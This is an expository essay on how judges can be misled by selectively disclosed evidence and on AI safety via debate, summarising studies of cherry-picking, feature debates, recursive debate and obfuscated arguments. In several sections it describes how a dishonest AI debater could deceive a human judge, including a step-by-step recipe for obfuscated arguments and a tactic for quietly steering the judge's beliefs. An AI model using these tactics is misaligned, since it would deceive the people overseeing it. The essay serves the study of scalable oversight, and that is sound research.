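In the water example, an adviser who may show any number of the ten measurements would have to show them all. The judge's error variance would then be 0.1 instead of 0.34, but the judge would have to read all ten. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a judge with little time to read may do better by agreeing to look at only one item. If data are easy to gather and the errors are normally distributed, the adviser will collect a very large pool to find that item, and the highest measurement in such a pool is extremely informative.

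A judge needs less scepticism when an interested party has an opponent. Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that an unsophisticated decision maker can still reach the right decision if the parties have opposed interests and can prove what they know. Suppose a naive judge has to guess a number from 1 to 5 and always guesses 3 after silence, while both advocates can prove the number. The advocate who wants a high guess will reveal a 4 or 5, and the opponent will reveal a 1 or 2. If the number is 3, neither needs to speak. The judge is right every time without inferring anything from silence.

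Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar conclusion about opponents who commission evidence before knowing how it will turn out. Each side designs a study, and the judge sees the designs and the results. Either side could choose a study that reveals the truth, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation, and because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more. If the judge remained uncertain in a way that favoured one side, the other would gain from a more revealing study. When there are two possible answers, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium unless both sides are indifferent to what the judge learns.

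That result depends on the range of studies available. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can reduce what the judge learns when each side can choose from only a few studies. The persuaders in their model also can't withhold a disappointing result, whereas a debater usually sees the evidence first and then decides what to mention.

### When the judge doesn't know how much is missing

Unravelling depends on the judge knowing that the adviser has something to show. In the number game, suppose the adviser knows the number only half the time and can't prove ignorance. A silent adviser might now simply not know the number. The judge's best guess after silence therefore rises from 1 to about 2.6, and an adviser with a 1 or a 2 can safely stay silent, because the judge can't distinguish them from an adviser who doesn't know the number. Ronald Dye published a model of this kind in 1985.

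*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) extends the problem to large datasets. Suppose 60% of patients recover if a drug works and 40% if it doesn't. A company tests a useless drug on 1,000 patients, and 400 recover. If the company drops 333 of the patients who stayed ill, it can submit 400 recoveries out of 667 patients, or about 60%. The submission looks exactly like a complete trial of a drug that works.

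A judge who doesn't know that the trial had 1,000 patients won't know to ask about the other 333, and can only be somewhat suspicious of everyone, including an honest company that tested a working drug on 667 patients. In Gao's model, uncertainty about the amount of data therefore helps senders who have a lot of data and a bad product, at the expense of those who have little data and a good one, and the deception disappears as the uncertainty does.

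Rappoport (2025) concludes in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* that a judge should respond less favourably to every message from an adviser when the judge expects the adviser to have more evidence. For example, three documents should persuade a judge less if they come from a firm with a vast archive than from someone who probably owns only three.

Uncertainty about the pool size also makes the correction in the water example less accurate. The highest of 100 measurements is on average 2.51 above the truth. A judge who wrongly believes there were only ten subtracts 1.54 and has a mean squared error of about 1.1, slightly worse than with a random measurement. If pools of 10 and 100 are equally likely and the judge knows this, the judge subtracts about 2.02 and has a mean squared error of 0.5. That is better than with a random measurement but worse than if the judge knew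 the pool size, whether it was 10 or 100. When two opponents see the same measurements, the judge can take the midpoint of the two they present, which needs no correction for pool size.

### How sceptical people are

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had people play the number game in a laboratory. The senders nearly always showed the highest numbers, as the theory predicts, but some hid middling ones. Hiding these numbers helped the senders because receivers guessed too high when shown nothing. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would respond were correct on average, so they were exploiting a mistake that receivers really made.

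Receivers improved when they learned the hidden number immediately after each round, and senders then came closer to revealing everything. Feedback about the whole group worked much more slowly. When players also kept the same role throughout, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Jin and colleagues suggest that people buying houses or cars are in a similar position, because they buy too rarely to learn what a seller's silence means. A judge of hard questions may be even worse off if nobody ever reveals the right answer.

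In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how 414 students responded to chosen evidence as well as to silence. In each round, a sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it. The sender could then show some of these balls to a receiver, up to a limit of either one or three. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had. Each ball carried a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow one. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses about the colour, and senders earned more when the receiver thought red was likely.

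The strength of three As as evidence for red depends heavily on how many balls the sender chose from. If the three balls are random, each A has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of red, and together they favour red by 91 to 1. A naive judge would use that ratio even when the sender chose which balls to show. If the sender chose them from ten balls, the ratio is only about 13 to 1, because 7% of senders with a yellow urn would also have three As to show. If the sender chose from 50 balls, 89% of senders with a yellow urn would have three As to show, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

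A judge can still learn more overall from three balls chosen from ten than from three random balls. A sender with a red urn has three As 90% of the time, so failing to show them is strong evidence for yellow. Farina and colleagues measured how much an ideal judge could have learned from the messages senders sent, as a correlation with the colour of the urn. The correlation was 0.73 when senders had exactly three balls, 0.82 when they chose three from ten, and 0.39 when they chose three from 50. The rise from 0.73 to 0.82 is less certain than the fall to 0.39, because its statistical significance depends on how one runs the test.

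Real receivers learned less. Their guesses had correlations of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.15 with the colour of the urn, so they got almost none of the extra information in the best three of ten. They adjusted in the right direction, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% on average if the sender had one ball and 64% if the sender had 50. Their guesses were still between 5 and 12 percentage points too high on average, depending on the number of balls.

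Some senders made the receivers' task easier. In the version with three balls from 50, about one in six senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. These scruples partly explain why the ideal judge's figure was 0.39 when the theory predicted 0.22. An AI system rewarded in training only for winning would have no such incentive to hold back.

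Senders in that version already filled 97% of the places, so requiring them to show all three balls would have changed little. Their choice of which balls to show misled the receivers.

### When an adviser would rather not choose

Suspicion can hurt advisers so much that they would do better to give up choosing what to present. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) show this with policy proposals instead of evidence. A proposer privately sees several possible policies and puts one forward. A responder then accepts it or keeps the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. A policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, where x is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a random policy is worth 1 to each on average.

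Suppose first that the responder can't evaluate proposals at all. The proposer picks the policy with the highest x. With three policies to choose from, the highest x averages 1.83, so the responder still gains a little by accepting. With four, it averages 2.08, so the responder rejects everything.

Suppose there are eight policies and the responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, for fear of being caught. But a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only 17% of the time, and the average gains are 0.58 for the proposer and 0.10 for the responder. Both would do better if they picked a policy at random, with average gains of 0.90 and 1.03.

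Opposing debaters can't both gain from random selection, because in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. The trap arises only when the parties' interests partly overlap, as the proposer's and responder's do. An honest adviser and a judge are in a similar position if the judge can't check the advice and knows that a dishonest adviser would have picked something equally impressive.

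## When limited room for evidence lets a false answer win

A judge who sees only a few facts may decide wrongly even if all of them are true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which both sides know everything and neither can lie, but each can show the judge only a fixed number of facts. In this model, whether the true answer wins depends heavily on the kind of question.

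### Debates about features

They call their model a feature debate. It resembles the pixel game, with a whole world in place of the picture. The world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function f of these features, and its true answer also lies between 0 and 1. The debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each answers with any number from 0 to 1.
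2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge works out the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, giving more weight to likelier worlds. Call this estimate e.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to e wins, and gains the difference between the two distances.

If e is 0.8 and the answers are 0.9 and 0.5, the first debater gains 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, and the second loses 0.2.

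The judge calculates perfectly but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features because the judge can check one feature, so an opponent could expose any lie.

A debater does best by giving the answer the judge will end up believing. If e will be 0.5 whatever the debaters reveal, both should answer 0.5, even if they know the truth is 1. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

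If the true answer depends on at most N features, the error is zero. Either debater alone can reveal all of those features, and nothing the opponent reveals can then lead the judge to a false answer. A debater who gives a false answer will therefore lose to an opponent who gives the true one.

If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum of 1. The judge has room for 2N features, enough to cover them all. But the honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent has no reason to reveal the last one.

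### When one side has to show everything

Suppose a raffle ticket with six digits has won, and a judge has to decide whether it did. Alice argues that it won, but she can reveal only five facts. She shows that the first five digits match the winning number, while Bob reveals irrelevant facts such as the weather. The sixth digit had a one in ten chance of matching, so the judge ends up assigning a 10% probability to the ticket having won. If each place on the ticket had a thousand possible symbols instead of ten, that probability would be 0.1%, and the judge's error would be almost 1.

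Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs much more room than the other. To prove that K facts all hold, the honest debater must reveal all K. If the ticket had lost, Bob could have proved it with a single wrong digit. (A selection-aware judge would notice that he never showed one.)

Winning tickets are one in a million, so the judge's average error over all tickets is tiny. Some other questions go wrong every time.

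### When the last fact decides

A stairwell has one light and five switches, and the light is on if an odd number of switches are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who knows the positions of four switches still can't tell whether the light is on. If each debater can reveal four switches, both should give 0.5 as the probability that the light is on, because an opponent can defeat any more confident answer by not revealing the fifth switch. The error is then 0.5 for every arrangement of the switches, which is no worse than the judge's error before the debate.

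A judge with stronger expectations can be confidently wrong. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 5% chance of being up, when in fact all five are up:

| Switches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate that the light is on | 20% | 83% | 14% | 91% | 5% | 100% |

The judge keeps expecting the remaining switches to be down, so each new switch reverses the verdict. Kovařík and Carey call debates like this unstable.

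If the judge's 5% is correct, all five switches will be up only about once in 3.2 million times. But this could happen often if the judge's estimate is wrong, for example because the judge doesn't know that people in this building usually leave the switches up.

### Doubts that take longer to answer than to raise

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a stored blood sample is reliable. Alice correctly says it is, and she has five reveals. She uses three to show that staff labelled, sealed and stored the sample properly, and the judge is then 99% sure that it is reliable.

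Bob reveals that the freezer lost power one night. The judge had put the chance of a power cut at only 1%, so it had hardly affected the judge's estimate that the sample is intact. But a power cut ruins the sample unless the backup generator started, the generator had enough fuel, and the freezer door stayed shut. If the judge gives each of these an even chance, the estimate drops to 12.5%. All three are true, but Alice has only two reveals left, so the estimate ends at 50%.

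Bob needed one reveal to raise the doubt, and Alice needed three to answer it. He also has reveals left to raise other doubts, and if he speaks last, she can't answer his last doubt.

This is consistent with the guarantee for answers that depend on at most N features. The answer here depended on at least seven features, including the power cut and the three facts about the backup, although it seemed to depend on only three. A judge who counts only the obvious features will make the debate too short.

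### Whether the last speaker wins

One way to detect a bad debate is to run it again with the speakers in the opposite order. Suppose the debaters in the stairwell have two reveals each, the judge again expects the switches to be down, and all five are up. If both debaters play as well as possible, the judge's final probability for "on" is 83% when the debater arguing for it speaks last, and 14% when the opponent does.

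These estimates are 69 percentage points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by about 35 points or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest treating a large last-mover advantage as a warning sign. The 2018 pixel games fit this, since speaking second helped the honest debater most in the version where judges were least accurate.

A small last-mover advantage is little reassurance, though, because in the raffle example the judge ends at 10% whoever speaks last. Kovařík and Carey note that real debates may favour the first speaker, because first impressions can anchor a judge.

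### A hundred equal items

In the examples so far, the meaning of one fact depends on others. In the simplest alternative, the items of evidence are independent, and each adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the judge's log-odds. Each debater then does best by showing the N strongest items for their side, and the order of speaking doesn't matter.

Even so, the judge can miss nearly all of the truth's advantage. Suppose there are 100 items of evidence, each favouring one side by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Sixty favour the truth and 40 favour the falsehood, the expected split if the hypotheses are mirror images. If the judge started at even odds and saw all 100 items, the odds would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the truth.

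If each debater now shows ten items, the honest debater's items multiply the odds by about 58 and the dishonest debater's items divide them by the same amount. The judge is back at even odds.

Random selection would do much better. In a random sample of 20 items, most items support the truth 78% of the time, and the two sides tie 12% of the time. A judge who sided with the majority and tossed a coin to break ties would be right 84% of the time. Opposed selection beat random selection in the 2018 pixel games, but here it removes the difference in supporting items that the judge needs to see.

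A judge who accounts for each side's selection of evidence would do no better if both sides were certain to have at least ten items to show, because seeing ten from each would then be expected whichever hypothesis was true.

Kovařík and Carey give a formula for the judge's error. The judge's final log-odds fall short of the correct log-odds by the total strength of the unshown evidence for the truth minus that of the unshown evidence for the falsehood. Here the honest debater has 50 unshown items and the dishonest debater has 30, so the shortfall is 20 items, which is the truth's entire lead.

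### More room, or a few strong items

More room helps only once the dishonest debater runs out of evidence. If each side can show 40 items, the judge sees 80 of the 100 and is still at even odds. If each can show 50, the honest debater shows ten more items than the dishonest one, which gives odds of 58 to 1. The judge reaches the full 3,300 to 1 only if each side can show 60.

Unequal strength can help much sooner. Replace ten of the 100 items with stronger ones that have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the hypotheses are mirror images, we should expect eight of these to favour the truth and two to favour the falsehood. The other 90 items split 54 to 36. Each side again shows its best ten:

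- The honest debater shows eight strong items and two weak ones.
- The dishonest debater shows two strong items and eight weak ones.

Only ten items have changed, but the judge's odds are now about 360 to 1 in favour of the truth. With the full evidence, they would be about 6 million to 1, so the judge still misses most of the evidence but easily gets the right answer.

Unequal strength can also favour the falsehood if the hypotheses aren't mirror images. In the earlier example of a drug that might cause a rash, if the drug is harmless but one patient in the pool has a rash anyway, that patient outweighs ten patients without one, and the judge ends up favouring the falsehood by about 9 to 1.

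If the debaters show their strongest items first, the judge can limit how much the remaining evidence could matter, because no unshown item can be stronger than the last one the same side showed. If the last items shown have a ratio of 1.01, the other 80 could together change the odds by a factor of at most 2.2, and the judge can safely stop. With a ratio of 1.5, the limit is about 120 trillion, which is too large to help the judge decide whether to stop.

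Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for questions with infinitely many features, as long as each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most 1 and the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, 25 digits from each side keep the error below about 3%. But somebody has to know beforehand which features matter most, and the debaters may disagree about that too.

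### Telling the judge what was left out

If the judge in the 100-item example knew that one side had 50 items left and the other 30, all of equal strength, ten items from each would be enough to work out the full odds. But the dishonest debater would have a reason to exaggerate how many items it had left, so the judge would need a way to check the totals.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows when a few random checks are enough to expose a false answer. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as support. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be on her list wrongly. That is at least a quarter of her list, so checking a random paper from it has at least a 25% chance of exposing her.

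In the 100-item example, a dishonest debater who claimed 60 items instead of 40 would have 20 false entries on the list. Checking ten entries at random would expose at least one false one more than 98% of the time. The judge would look at no more items than that debater would have shown, but the items would now be informative because they were chosen at random.

A claim that holds by a narrow margin is much harder to check. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false entry could reverse the result, and ruling that out requires checking all 50. To address this, Li and colleagues let the opponent object that a claim is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Their measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is 4 for the two-thirds majority, which corresponds to the 25% chance of exposing a lie. For a claim that n facts all hold, it is n. So the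 raffle question is also hard to spot-check, because one wrong digit among six makes Alice's claim false. It was already unfair because she had to show every digit.

Even an accurate total may not have its full effect on human judges. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave people a complete count of the experts on each side of an issue. Some participants also read one comment from each side. An experiment with 393 people covered four economic issues, two on which experts largely agreed and two on which they were split (Pacific Standard, *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*). On a carbon tax, for example, 93 experts thought it would be effective and two disagreed (*Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*).

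People who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues with and without a consensus. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on the high-consensus issues. Koehler asked people how much the experts agreed, not which side was right, so the study doesn't measure judge accuracy. It does suggest that one example from each side can weaken the effect of a total that people can see.

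### Rules that reward the side with more to choose from

A judge can also learn which side has more evidence without asking for a total. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, but each may show only four. Both can find four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which economist has more.

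The politician could announce a preference for examples from countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to satisfy it. More generally, the politician can rank every set of four examples at random and favour whichever economist presents the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the one with more examples wins 99.8% of the time.

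The same rule would give the honest debater a 98.9% chance of winning in the 100-item example, where comparing ten items from each side gives 50%. But the honest debater would have to find the highest-ranked of about 75 billion possible sets. The rule also favors the side with more items, regardless of their strength. If the drug does cause a rash, 99% of patients are weak evidence that it doesn't, so the wrong side would nearly always win.

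Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, work through a case small enough to solve completely. Five equally important facts each support one of two sides, and the judge wants to choose the side with the majority but has room for only two arguments. There are 32 possible arrangements of the facts. If each side shows one fact and the judge just counts, 30 of these produce a tie, and tossing a coin gives 15 wrong verdicts on average. Better rules make far fewer mistakes:

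| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One side speaks and wins by showing any two facts | 10 |
| Both sides show one fact at the same time, best rule | 5 |
| One side speaks and must show two facts from an approved pair, best rule | 4 |
| One side shows a fact and the other answers it, best rule | 3 |

Under the best rule, only certain facts count as an answer to certain others. If the first speaker shows fact 1, for example, the second must reply with fact 2. Replying with fact 4 loses, even though fact 4 is equally good evidence, because that choice suggests to the judge that fact 2, which nobody showed, also supports the first speaker.

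People may already reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing one city where it had improved. Half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, though the question was about capital cities in general. The samples were small and the students were choosing a reply, not judging one, so this is only weak evidence of how judges behave.

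### Claims that an opponent can challenge

Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model simplifies debate by assuming that the debaters play perfectly and can't manipulate the judge or collude with each other. Real debaters may be unequally skilled, and one who is losing may complicate the argument in the hope of a lucky result.

Debaters can only reveal single features. The most important omission is broader claims that an opponent could challenge, like those players made in the cat-or-dog game. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to the success of debate, because someone describing the real world should find it easier to stay consistent.

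Letting a side make claims without proving them can eliminate the judge's mistakes. In Glazer and Rubinstein's five-fact example, suppose one side may list three facts that it says support it, and the other side wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. The judge then decides correctly in all 32 arrangements and never has to check more than one fact.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result in *Debate is efficient with your time*. If a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). Checking that 1,024 facts all hold takes 1,023 gates, so 13 bits are enough, whereas the honest side in a feature debate would have to reveal all 1,024 facts. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always find any false step.

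## Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step, and flaws nobody can locate

When debaters can make broad claims and challenge each other's, truth gains a new advantage. If a total is wrong, at least one of the parts that add up to it must be wrong too. The honest debater can point to that part and ask the opponent to break it down further, repeating this until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

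### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to 12. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice must then split that half too.

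| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 27 is prime, 28 is not |

The judge now checks 27, finds that it is 3 × 9, and rules against Alice. This took five additions and one test of a small number. Alice could have hidden her extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one of them would always have been false. If she had given the true total, she could have split it truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false count to point to.

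In Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters can only reveal single facts, the honest side would have to go through all 32 numbers. If the debaters can instead halve the disputed range at each step, doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes up to a trillion takes 40 steps. The same method works for a long deterministic simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step.

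### What an ideal debate can decide

Irving and colleagues turn this into a general result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the question, n. A method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A polynomial-time judge therefore represents someone who can do a reasonable amount of checking but not an exhaustive search.

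What such a judge can decide depends on who else takes part:

- Alone, the judge can decide the problems in the class P, which are those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With one adviser who supplies a solution, the judge can decide the problems in NP, where a proposed solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.
- With two debaters who exchange a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

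Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time, storing only the current number and a running total.

The proof relies on a standard theorem that any PSPACE problem can be restated as the question of whether Alice, moving first, can win a particular game however Bob plays. The debate consists of playing that game, and the judge scores the final position. If the answer to the original problem is yes, Alice can always win, and if it is no, Bob can.

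The judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters, Alice and Bob, first complete the whole debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For any PSPACE problem, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

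They put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20 for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum, because a judge who reads only 19 bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most about 524,000 places to look, so some of the million bits could never affect the verdict. If the calculation has a trillion steps, their formula gives an upper limit of 43 bits, which is still tiny.

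Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob beats Alice at counting primes only if he knows which half of her count is wrong. If she counts the primes among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits, finding the error would take him about 10³⁰ steps by the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite. The theorems prove that the honest side has a winning line of argument, but not that a real debater could find it. Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to reach that limit.

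### Errors that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials of this kind of debate on physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

Dishonest debaters had been evading questions in free-text debates, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and narrowed each round to one claim. The team also tried to stop debaters from changing what they had meant by a word, in part by putting questions about an earlier statement to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

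These rules addressed evasion but left the dishonest side with a better tactic. A debater could build a long argument for a false answer in which both sides knew there was an error but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and give a recipe for making one:

1. Choose a relevant claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
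2. Argue that the claim is true, and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend each of these points in the same way.

Their example from formal logic shows why this works. A dishonest debater defending a false answer, F, picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

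Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made for testing cryptography, which nobody had factored when they wrote. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to reliably identify a false one.

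As far as the researchers could tell, it was possible to construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying. They were reporting their experience, without win rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. But the logic example shows that the method doesn't depend on physics.

### Why a low chance of error per step doesn't help

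Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know which one, and can truthfully say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Repeatedly halving the argument no longer helps, because the debater has to guess which half contains the error. Ten guesses in a row lead to the error in about one debate in 1,000. In the other 999, the judge sees the honest debater challenge a correct step.

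Checking more steps is slow. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, twenty steps chosen at random have a 2% chance of including the error, and a 95% chance requires checking 950. The judge may also make mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, checking all 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms along with the one real error.

The debaters could give a probability for each step instead of a yes or no, but the result then depends on how the judge scores those probabilities. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. A judge who favours whichever forecast was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalises overconfidence when the claim turns out to be false. Honest forecasts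 score better on average under this rule, but if only one step in 1,000 is false, the dishonest debater very rarely incurs the penalty.

The judge can't reject a long argument whenever an opponent says it contains an unknown error, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an honest argument also has 1,000 steps, all correct and all necessary. The dishonest opponent says each step has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which would leave only a 5% chance that the whole argument is sound. The judge checks 20 steps and finds no error. But if the opponent's estimate were right, the judge would still find no error 94% of the time, so the judge learns almost nothing from the check.

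| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| False steps out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that 20 random checks find no error | 100% | 98% |
| What the opponent can say | There is an error, but I can't find it | There is an error, but I can't find it |

Honest arguments in the physics debates were often this fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two that already had 20 to 30 steps, with much of the argument still to come. The largest disagreement about any single final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

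Sometimes the honest debater can show that the two arguments differ. With RSA-2048, the judge might learn that mathematicians can easily check the proof behind the quick test, while finding factors is extremely hard. The judge then has reason to trust the proof if an opponent finds no error in it, but has no reason to think the number is prime just because an opponent finds no factor. In the physics debates, an expert's suspicion of a bad argument may come from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey to a judge step by step.

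Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it if it were false. The argument must therefore be either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full.

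### When the truth takes longer to explain

Needing a long argument may put the truth at a disadvantage even when nobody obfuscates. A false idea can be short and attractive, while the correct explanation is long and gives an opponent more to attack. A debater can argue that heavy things always fall faster by dropping a hammer and a feather, but the reply has to explain gravity, mass and air resistance. Suppose each attack on a correct step has a 2% chance of making the judge doubt it. If the opponent attacks every step, a five-step explanation survives 90% of the time and a 50-step explanation only 36%.

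Irving and colleagues give the best reply, which is that a debate follows a single line of argument. Most long explanations are long because they cover many separate points, and the opponent has to choose one. Debaters can split even a chain of reasoning by stating what the first half establishes and then choosing which half to discuss, so narrowing 50 steps to one takes six rounds. If the opponent gets one challenge and loses when it fails, the honest debater wins 98% of the time, however long the explanation is.

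But this assumes that the opponent can't predict which steps the judge will get wrong. If 2% of correct steps look wrong to the judge and the opponent can recognise them, a 50-step explanation has a 64% chance of containing at least one. The honest debater then loses as often as if the opponent had attacked every step. Longer explanations put the honest debater at a disadvantage unless the judge is reliable about single steps or makes mistakes that nobody can foresee.

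### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through it and names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice has to spell everything out, so she can't hide an error behind a claim that Bob is unable to evaluate.

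If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater needs to do work proportional to about T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. That is only slightly more work than carrying out the argument once. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's. It assumes that the debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge any step.

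People don't always agree, so another version uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters whether the study has such a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

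This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the human judgements. Let K be the most that the probability of the final answer can change, in percentage points, when the probabilities of the human judgements each change by up to one point. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published rules require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because they test Alice's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point. That number comes from a proof, and the test would have to be much looser in practice. If every step is critical, K can be as large as the number of steps, T. The method saves nothing once K reaches about the square root of T, which is 1,000 for an argument with a million steps.

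The full argument must also be short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers AI systems that solve problems using learned shortcuts. If a solution uses a million shortcuts and justifying each one to a person takes a million steps, the full argument has a trillion steps. Alice could instead list the shortcuts and justify only the one that Bob disputes, which takes two million steps in all. But this allows obfuscation again, because she can list claims that neither debater knows how to check.

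The same post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice knows how to check such claims. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no, he reveals the factor. This works only if Bob can make up questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from real ones. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography in which making up a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one.

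Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some freedom in what they tell the judge. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater who slightly misstates the probabilities used in the 2023 rules, by too little to lose the debate. Each report reveals slightly more than it should about some other matter, and the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could use this to influence what the judge believes about a question that nobody is debating. They propose looking for errors that persist over many rounds, which limits this tactic but requires more work from the judge.

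### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short, branching form of debate but change what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each answer is.
2. Alice breaks her answer into a few smaller claims.
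3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
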